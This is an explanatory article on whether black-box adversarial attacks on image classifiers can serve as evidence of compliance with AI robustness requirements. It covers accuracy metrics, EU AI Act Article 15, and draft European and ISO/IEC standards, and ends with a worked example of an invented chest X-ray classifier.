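# Black-box adversarial attacks as evidence of compliance with AI robustness standards

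## What an attack result can and cannot show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known examples are images that a model misclassifies after a change too faint for a person to notice. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) traces the discovery of adversarial examples to 2013 and gives later cases from speech recognition, text classification and large language models. The search for such inputs is called an attack, and it is the usual way to test a model's robustness, its ability to keep giving the right output when someone tampers with the input. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, now require certain AI systems to be robust, so attack results could be used as legal evidence.

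*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, March 2026) proposes using a black-box attack to prove that a model is not robust, as a tool for assessing compliance with prospective standards. This raises the question of what a successful or failed attack establishes about the system under test.

### The definition, with one classifier as an example

Take a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and suppose that $f(x)=y$. A second input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $f$ at $x$ if

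$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\ne y.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the tester allows. The double bars stand for a distance, which the tester has to choose. Chistyakova and Pautov use the largest change to any single number in the input, written $\ell_\infty$. Others use straight-line distance, written $\ell_2$, under which a big change to a few pixels can count as much as a small change to many.

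CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attack, includes a network with standard training and no defence against attackers. This network classifies 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. When an attacker may change each number by up to 8, its accuracy falls to 0.0%, although a person would still see the same objects in the altered photographs.

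The definition makes sense only if changes within the budget leave the correct label the same. With a large enough budget, a tester could repaint the cat as a ship, and "ship" would then be the right answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore uses limits within which the correct label should stay the same. It also describes robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A rotated or colour-shifted photograph can lie far outside the budget, and a test within the budget gives no information about how a model would classify it.

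### White-box and black-box access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its gradients. The attacker can use the gradients to compute which direction of change across all the pixels most increases the model's error. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, which may be a probability for every category or just the winning label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks.

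An $x'$ that meets the two conditions above is an adversarial example however the tester found it, so a black-box success counts as much as a white-box success. When an attack fails, the tester's access matters a great deal, because a tester with less information will usually miss more adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues examined an earlier leaderboard built on RayS, then a state-of-the-art black-box attack that needs only the winning label, and found that the leaderboard's figures tended to overstate robustness even compared with the defenders' own evaluations.

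Black-box attacks can still add to what white-box attacks find. RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a suite of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, Square Attack. The attacks run in sequence, each on the inputs that the previous ones failed to break. One classifier on the leaderboard kept 18.50% accuracy under the standard suite, but a further gradient-based run together with thirty restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

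### How testers score an attack

A test set has $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The set $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $A(x)$ is the altered input that a particular attack returns. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever allowed change anyone makes:

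$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{for every}\ x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\big].$$

Attacked accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after one particular attack:

$$\text{attacked accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(A(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

Attack success rate counts the attacker's wins. Chistyakova and Pautov start from inputs that the model gets right, which gives

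$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{number of}\ i\ \text{with}\ f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(A(x_i))\ne y_i}{\text{number of}\ i\ \text{with}\ f(x_i)=y_i}.$$

On this convention, attacked accuracy equals clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

Papers calculate the attack success rate over different sets of inputs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set, so an input that the model misclassified before the attack counts as a success for the attacker. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 79.21% clean accuracy and 68.39% attacked accuracy. Its attack success rate is 13.7% over the inputs it first classified correctly and 31.6% over all inputs. A requirement that caps the attack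 success rate at 20% would pass this network under the first calculation and fail it under the second, and the requirement may not specify which to use.

The rate also depends on the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Cinà and colleagues warn that an attack can do well at one budget and badly at another, so some testers plot accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at only one.

### One counterexample refutes, many failures do not prove

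"This model is robust at $x$" is a statement about every allowed input. Mangal and colleagues write it as

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')=f(x).$$

One valid adversarial example disproves a robustness claim about every $x'$, even if the model behaves well on all other inputs. A failed attempt shows only that the particular $x'$ tried is not a counterexample.

This is serious in practice because there are so many candidates. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and a budget of 8 steps, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, which allows roughly $10^{3780}$ different images. If the model accepts numbers on a continuous scale, the set is infinite. A tester could in principle prove robustness by trying every image in the finite set, but a million queries would cover only a negligible fraction of it. Attackers do not search at random, and a failure by a strong attack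 is better evidence of robustness than a failure by a weak one, but it is still not proof. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples that exist.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual contest for software that checks neural networks, whose rules treat reported proofs and reported violations differently. The right answer to a test problem is generally not known in advance. If one tool reports a proof that a property holds and another reports a violation, the violation is accepted if and only if the tool that reported it produces a valid counterexample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

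In earlier editions of the competition, the organisers tolerated small numerical discrepancies, so a counterexample lying slightly outside the allowed region could count as valid. In principle, one tool could prove a property, another could submit such a counterexample to it, and the judges would have to mark both correct. In 2026 the organisers required the submitted input to satisfy the limits exactly and ran it through a fixed version of reference software to check the network's actual output. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but the judges no longer use it to penalise a tool that proved the property.

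All of this applies to individual inputs. A claim about a whole model is more likely to take the form "robust accuracy of at least 60% on this test set", which a single adversarial example does not disprove. If the test set has 10,000 inputs, a challenger must show that the model fails on more than 4,000 of them, including those it misclassifies without any attack.

### Certified, robust and attacked accuracy

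A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof, or a proof with a stated probability of error, that no allowed change alters the model's output at a given input. Let $C(x)=1$ if a certification method produces such a proof at $x$, and $C(x)=0$ if it does not. Then

$$\text{certified accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ C(x_i)=1\big].$$

On the same inputs and under the same threat model (the statement of what the attacker wants, knows, may change and may spend), the three accuracies always stand in one order:

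$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

If the model classifies $x$ correctly and a sound proof shows that no allowed change alters its prediction, the model is robust at $x$, so every input that counts towards certified accuracy also counts towards robust accuracy. If the model is right on every allowed input, it is right on the one the attack returned, so every input that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards attacked accuracy. The first inference fails if the certification method is unsound, and if a certificate has some probability of error, so does the comparison. The second inference fails if the attack exceeds its budget.

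People want the middle quantity, but it is generally intractable to compute. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed it for some small classifiers of handwritten digits in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, so all three numbers are available for those networks. The table includes two of these networks, with accuracies calculated from the published error rates, alongside larger networks for which only the outer two numbers are available.

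| Network and perturbation budget | Clean | Attacked | Robust (exact) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| Digits, 0.4 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| CIFAR-10 "student", 2/255 (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 68.39% | unknown | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 "teacher", 2/255 (Melis and colleagues) | 88.67% | 72.41% | unknown | about 0% |
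| CIFAR-10 small network, 8/255 (RobustBench) | 44.73% | 32.64% | unknown | 32.24% |

In the first row, the outer numbers bracket robust accuracy closely. The attack, a strong white-box one, missed 27 vulnerable digits out of 10,000, and the certificates available at the time failed to cover 144 digits on which the network was robust. At the larger budget in the second row, the same attack overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Someone who had only the attack result could not have told whether the overstatement was small or large.

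The two networks from Melis and colleagues are a "teacher" trained on adversarial examples and a "student" that learned from it under a method that also makes proofs easier. The student's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 65.08% and its attacked accuracy of 68.39%. The teacher's attacked accuracy is four points higher, at 72.41%, but the verification software could not prove robustness on any of the first ten inputs within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher's certified accuracy of zero reflects this absence of proof and isn't evidence of weakness. Its robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 72.41%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

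Accuracy under attack also depends on both the model and the attack, so it can drop while the model stays the same. One classifier on RobustBench had 71.28% accuracy against AutoAttack. It was based on an earlier network, and its accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples computed on that network.

These bounds describe only the inputs in the test set. Extending them to the inputs a system will meet in use requires a further statistical step, for which Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality. At 95% confidence, the inequality allows for an error of about 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 randomly drawn inputs and about 12 points with 100.

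Readers of test reports should check which quantity each term refers to. The RobustBench leaderboard lists attacked accuracy as "robust accuracy". *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the same term for the share of inputs that a verification method certifies. Tjeng and colleagues call the exact value "adversarial accuracy". A supplier who states a "robust accuracy of 65%" may therefore be reporting an upper bound, a lower bound or the exact value.

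### Two meanings of "certification"

In machine learning, "certification" usually refers to a proof. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines a robustness certification as a neighbourhood of an input on which the classifier's predictions stay constant. But researchers use the word loosely. Mangal and colleagues find it applied to a way of training models, to measuring certified accuracy on a test set, and to a check during use that withholds the model's answer when no proof is available.

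*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes certification in product regulation as an independent third party confirming that a product meets precisely defined requirements. The certificate covers the whole product and rests on whatever evidence the scheme accepts, such as documents, inspections or tests. A robustness certificate, by contrast, covers one model at one input under one perturbation budget, and a computer program can issue thousands of them in an afternoon without an assessment body.

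Regulatory certification and mathematical certification of robustness do not imply each other. An assessment body could certify an AI system on the basis of attack tests alone, without proof of robustness at any input. A developer could hold mathematical robustness certificates for most of a test set and still fail an assessment, because the perturbation budget was too small for the intended use or because the system did not meet other legal requirements. Published work sometimes confuses the two senses. Cinà and colleagues warn about a model "certified as robust" on the basis of a weak attack. No attack can provide a mathematical certificate, but a regulatory certificate could be issued on that basis, and their concern is that a better attack would then easily fool the certified model.

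## What the law and the draft standards require

In the EU, an attack result can serve as legal evidence only if it bears on the requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI systems that serve as safety components of products covered by those laws are also high-risk.

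### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no number for that level. It also requires them to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It specifies no methods itself, sets no deadline, and does not mention cybersecurity by name.

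Under paragraph 3, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. An outside tester could therefore check an attack result against the provider's published statements as well as against the law.

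Paragraphs 4 and 5 each cover part of what machine-learning researchers usually call robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate attacks. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Its list of AI-specific threats includes adversarial examples, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

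The same mistake can thus fall under either paragraph. If a camera misreads a road sign, the failure belongs to paragraph 4 when the cause is fog and to paragraph 5 when the cause is a sticker someone designed to fool it. Black-box attacks simulate this kind of deliberate interference, so their results are mainly evidence about what the Act calls cybersecurity, even though researchers classify them under robustness. Someone who checks only standards with "robustness" in the title could miss the relevant rules.

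Paragraph 5 is also stricter in wording than paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues note that paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient", with no qualifier. Taken literally, paragraph 5 would forbid any successful attack, a standard few image classifiers could meet. The rest of paragraph 5 softens this requirement, because technical solutions have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and measures against adversarial examples are required "where appropriate".

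These measures include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. A provider might leave the model unchanged and add a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, or send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Paragraph 5 describes adversarial examples as inputs that make the *model* err, but it requires the *system* to be resilient. An attack on the model alone would bypass the filter and the reviewer, so its results would be incomplete evidence of whether the system complies.

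It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" in paragraph 5 includes ordinary users of the service, such as a loan applicant who adjusts harmless details of an application until the credit model approves it.

Article 8 of the Act helps define "appropriate" by linking the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 obliges the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but the provider has to choose the thresholds unless a standard supplies them. Nolte and colleagues address their analysis to the people who will fill this gap by writing the harmonised standards, the Commission's guidelines and the benchmarks under paragraph 2.

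### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendment left the text of Article 15 unchanged.

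The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Regulation's footnotes date the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the date of adoption as 29 May 2026, which cannot be right because it is earlier than both the Parliament's position and the Council's decision.

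Many systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, later units of the same design are exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Some systems also have other routes around a direct assessment under Article 15:

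- The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, already contained one such route. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The amendment repeats this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact. The original provision, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements untouched.
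- Under the amendment, the Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal protection. For those products it can limit the application of several articles, including Article 15.
- The amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission will write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules instead, to apply by 2 August 2028.

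The first of these matters most for attack tests, because adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity. According to the amendment's recitals, the Cyber Resilience Act route works only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A manufacturer would therefore still need grounds to declare that its product resists adversarial examples, but neither law prescribes an attack test for this.

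### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

The AI Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. After publication, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. If it does, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

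Providers may prove compliance without following the standard, but they then have to justify their own methods. Following the standard creates a rebuttable presumption of conformity. An authority can still find that the system breaches the Act, but it has to supply the evidence, which might include a black-box attack.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together on AI, to write the standards. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, whose providers have separate duties and a code of practice.

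One standard supporting the Act is finished: EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that it was the first to be published. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026, so some sources date the standard to July and others to October. EN 18286 governs how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that the provider's system withstands attack.

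The standard for robustness is much further behind. The Commission's request has separate items for accuracy and robustness. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, CEN-CENELEC planned to cover both in an "AI trustworthiness framework", together with logging, transparency and human oversight. The framework is numbered prEN 18229, where "pr" marks a draft.

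The drafters first combined accuracy and robustness in Part 2. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, shows the joint text at stage 30.99 on 5 May 2026, meaning the committee draft had been approved to go to enquiry. Instead, the project split. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is Part 5, which DIN, the German standards body, opened as a new project on 4 August 2026, according to its own *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, which lists no draft.

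DIN's entry for the joint Part 2, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2027), is still online and offers a draft dated January 2027. The entry may be left over from before the split. Its abstract is also an unreliable guide to the content, because it describes a document about transparency.

### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

The document most relevant to black-box attacks is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a May 2026 draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Its stated aim is to support Article 15(5), and its scope repeats that paragraph's list of threats almost word for word. It is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal.

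The free preview contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. For the requirements themselves, only the table of contents is public. It lists these clauses on adversarial examples and testing:

| Clause | Heading |
|---|---|
| 10.3 | Adversarial attacks or model evasion, with subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control |
| 11.2 | Life cycle triggers |
| 11.5.2 | Identification of relevant adversarial attacks |
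| 11.5.3 | Test design and execution |
| 11.5.4 | Attacker knowledge assumptions |
| 11.8 | Composite and red-team testing |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria |

The draft thus treats adversarial testing as a separate subject. A rule about black-box and white-box access would most likely appear in the clause on attacker knowledge. Judging by its heading, that clause could require a particular level of access or only require the tester to record which level was used.

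The clause on acceptance criteria starts on page 39, as do the clauses before and after it, so it takes up less than a page. That leaves little room for separate pass marks for medical scanners, face recognition and credit scoring. A general instruction for providers to set and justify their own criteria would fit better, but this is a guess from the layout.

The definitions are public and looser than the mathematical one in the previous section. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". It gives no distance measure or perturbation budget. This wording can cover systems that do not sort inputs into categories, but two testers could disagree about whether a given input qualifies, for example if one counts any change of label and the other excludes changes too minor to matter in use.

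Two principles in the introduction limit what compliance would mean. Principle 3 states that security techniques are not equally mature for every kind of AI system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Principle 4 says that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" and aims at proportionate, evidence-based mitigation. A system could therefore comply with the standard and still have adversarial examples. An outsider who finds one would need further evidence to show non-compliance, for example that the provider ignored a well-known attack or missed its own acceptance criteria.

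The draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. This was more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue entry, 27 August 2025. The entry lists no enquiry result and gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. In October 2026, European Parliament Research still counted every standard except EN 18286 as under development. On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

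### The international series, ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. No part of it gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but it contains the most detailed public text on testing, and European drafters can borrow from it.

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 is a technical report from 2021 and imposes no requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) gives its scope as background on existing methods for assessing robustness. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a stated property. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* lists a European version as in development, with no recorded step after January 2023. The full texts of both parts are for sale, and their scopes are free to read.

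Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 covers statistical methods and is still a draft. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and Greece's standards body has posted the full text online. It came out in Germany in February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026).

The draft requires organisations to decide at the start which disturbances a system should withstand, to set thresholds and to justify them in writing. It then describes several kinds of assessment:

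- *Performance drop.* The tester measures performance under normal and abnormal conditions and subtracts one from the other. The system counts as robust if the drop stays below the threshold.
- *Targeted tests.* The tester applies a known disturbance, such as swapped letters in a text, and counts how often the system fails. The failure rate has to stay below the threshold.
- *Statistical reliability.* The tester estimates how probable a failure is and compares this with a critical probability.
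- *Separability and curvature.* These methods analyse the mathematical structure of the data and the network. The draft allows them only for comparing models, not as an absolute assessment.

The draft contains no numerical thresholds. An organisation has to derive them from the task, the context and accepted good practice. If it sets none at the start, it can set one during development based on a baseline evaluation. It could therefore measure its system first and then choose a threshold that the system already meets, as long as the written justification looks reasonable.

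The clause on statistical reliability asks how often a network fails under random disturbance. Let $D$ be a distribution of disturbed versions of an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The probability of failure is

$$p=\Pr_{x'\sim D}\big[f(x')\ne y\big],$$

and the network passes if the estimate of $p$ is below a critical value $p_c$. Plain sampling becomes expensive when $p_c$ is small. If a tester draws $N$ inputs and none of them fails, the 95% upper limit for $p$ is about $3/N$. To support a critical value of one in a million, the tester needs about three million draws without a failure.

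The draft therefore refers to techniques for simulating rare events. In one of these, multi-level splitting, the tester starts with inputs that bring the network somewhat closer to an error, then samples around them to find inputs that bring it closer still. The tester then multiplies the fractions of samples that pass each stage. If one in ten samples passes at each of six stages, the probability of an error is one in a million.

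According to the same clause, these methods are not sound, meaning that they offer no guarantee, but they can produce counterexamples. The more important limitation for an assessor is that attackers don't choose disturbances at random. A network can fail on fewer than one in a million random disturbances and still have an adversarial example that a directed search finds in a few thousand queries. Passing this kind of test is good evidence of resilience to accidental faults, the subject of Article 15(4), but much weaker evidence of resistance to attack.

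Under the clause, low uncertainty in a network's predictions also counts as a sign of robustness. The clause offers two measures of uncertainty: the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and how much the answer varies when the tester switches off random parts of the network. But networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence, so low uncertainty is not reliable evidence of robustness to them.

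The clause on measuring adversarial robustness comes last and is two sentences long. It proposes measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and it names the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) as ways to create the perturbation. FGSM calculates the gradient once and changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the error. PGD takes many smaller steps and moves the input back into the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. The clause also mentions an interpretability technique and ends its list with "etc".

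Both named attacks need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks in their usual form. The clause does not exclude black-box attacks, but it gives no guidance on them. It also does not specify a distance measure, a number of steps or restarts, or an attack adapted to the system's defences. Two laboratories could follow it and get very different results, since FGSM usually misses many adversarial examples that PGD finds. The clause does not specify whether the rate includes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

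### Voluntary texts from NIST and ETSI

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and discusses defences and their weaknesses. A contract or standard can use its terms to specify the kind of attacker assumed in a test. The taxonomy does not require testing or set pass marks.

The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop a voluntary risk-management framework. It also authorises NIST to support research on whether AI systems can withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks. The Act does not oblige companies to make their systems robust, so an attack result cannot show that a company has breached it.

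ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to the end of a system's life, and one requires security testing before release. The standard leaves the choice of attack and the acceptable result to the organisation applying it. Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, so it creates no presumption of conformity.

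### Status of each text in December 2026

| Text | Status | What it asks for | Attack test named? | Pass mark named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No | No |
| EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal | A quality management system | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
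| prEN 18229-5 | Project opened August 2026; no draft listed | Robustness requirements | No text yet | No text yet |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; sent to enquiry May 2026 | Measures against AI-specific attacks, with testing | Clause on adversarial testing; only headings public | Clause on acceptance criteria; only heading public |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | Nothing; gives background on methods | None required | No |
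| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Formal proof of robustness properties | No; uses proofs | User specifies the property |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft of December 2025 | Statistical assessment against thresholds set in advance | FGSM and PGD, as examples | User sets it |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published 2025; voluntary | Nothing; gives a taxonomy | None required | No |
| US National AI Initiative Act | Law | Standards work and a voluntary framework from NIST | No | No |
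| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; voluntary | Baseline security, including testing before release | No particular attack | No |

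## Turning a requirement into a testable claim with a pass mark

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but gives no measure or threshold, so no test can refute the claim that a system meets it. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Before testing, someone has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what").

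### Robustness of what, and to what

The aspect of performance to measure depends on which errors do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children, where missing some harmless videos is better than selecting a harmful one. The operator of a shoplifting detector may instead accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much the relevant changes can differ. In one, researchers ran six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths, on a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue images, and reported the attack success rates. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, without any attacker. Tamponi and colleagues treat both as assessments of robustness,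 but a classifier's results on one kind of test reveal little about how it would perform on the other.

### An invented medical image classifier

Suppose a company sells software that sorts chest X-rays into "suspicious" and "clear". Someone might tamper with an X-ray file, for example to support a false insurance claim, so the company makes this claim:

> A black-box attacker who may send 1,000 queries per image and change each pixel by at most 4/255 succeeds on at most 5% of the images that the system classifies correctly.

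At this limit, the attacker may make each pixel up to four steps lighter or darker. The company is invented, but the limits are realistic. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used the same two limits for query-based attacks on classifiers of everyday photographs.

In symbols, let $f$ be the system and $x$ an image with correct label $y$. Let $S(x)=1$ if an attack in the test plan finds, within its 1,000 queries, an altered image $x'$ with

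$$\max_j |x'_j-x_j|\le \tfrac{4}{255}\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\ne y,$$

and let $S(x)=0$ otherwise. If $D$ is the population of correctly classified images, the claim is

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[S(x)=1\big]\le 0.05.$$

A test can refute this, but only after the company and the tester have agreed on what each symbol stands for.

### The system version and the population of images

The symbol $f$ should stand for one exact version of the product, including the network's weights, the steps that prepare an image, the score above which the software reports "suspicious", and any filter that rejects odd uploads. Hardware matters too. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 warns that adapting a network to particular hardware can change its numerical accuracy and so its robustness, and recommends statistical tests of the effect. A result from the developer's server may therefore not hold for a compressed version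 inside a hospital scanner.

Testing the bare network is cheaper and makes the results easier to compare with published ones, but testing the whole product fits Article 15(5) better because that paragraph requires the system to be resilient.

The population $D$ determines where the result applies. For this product, it should cover the hospitals, machines and patient groups for which the company sells the software. A fixed public test set lets laboratories compare results, which is why Djilani and colleagues used the same image list as RobustBench, but developers can tune a system to public images. A fresh random sample from the intended hospitals gives better evidence of performance in use, and the calculations below depend on random sampling.

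Counting only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack separates the attacker's effect from ordinary errors. However, a classifier with 60% accuracy on unaltered images could still satisfy the claim, so the company needs a separate requirement for that accuracy.

### The allowed changes

A limit on the change per pixel is easy to check. The tester subtracts the original image from the altered one and compares the largest difference with the limit, so two laboratories will agree on whether an altered image is within the limit. Many published attacks and proof methods use the same kind of limit. If the limit is small, the correct diagnosis will usually be the same for both images.

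*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a photograph of rose hips to show that changes of equal pixel size can preserve or alter the correct label. A faint shadow on an X-ray could differ from its surroundings by only a few grey levels, so a small change could erase it. A radiologist should therefore look at some images altered up to the limit and check that the diagnosis still holds.

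More seriously, a pixel limit excludes many changes an attacker could make. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues point out in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) that an attacker who wanted to change every pixel of a camera image would have to alter everything in the camera's view or break into the system. Placing a sticker on an object is much easier. A sticker changes few pixels, but it can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 255 steps, more than sixty times the limit in the example.

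The limit also excludes most rotations, because turning an X-ray even a few degrees moves every edge in it. The ISO/IEC draft lists rotation among the changes a tester can use to check whether the output stays stable.

Whether the pixel limit is realistic depends on how the attacker reaches the image. Someone who tampers with an X-ray file can easily change every pixel slightly, and has a reason to keep the changes small if a doctor will also look at the image. For a camera that reads road signs, a test with the same limit would miss the most practical attacks.

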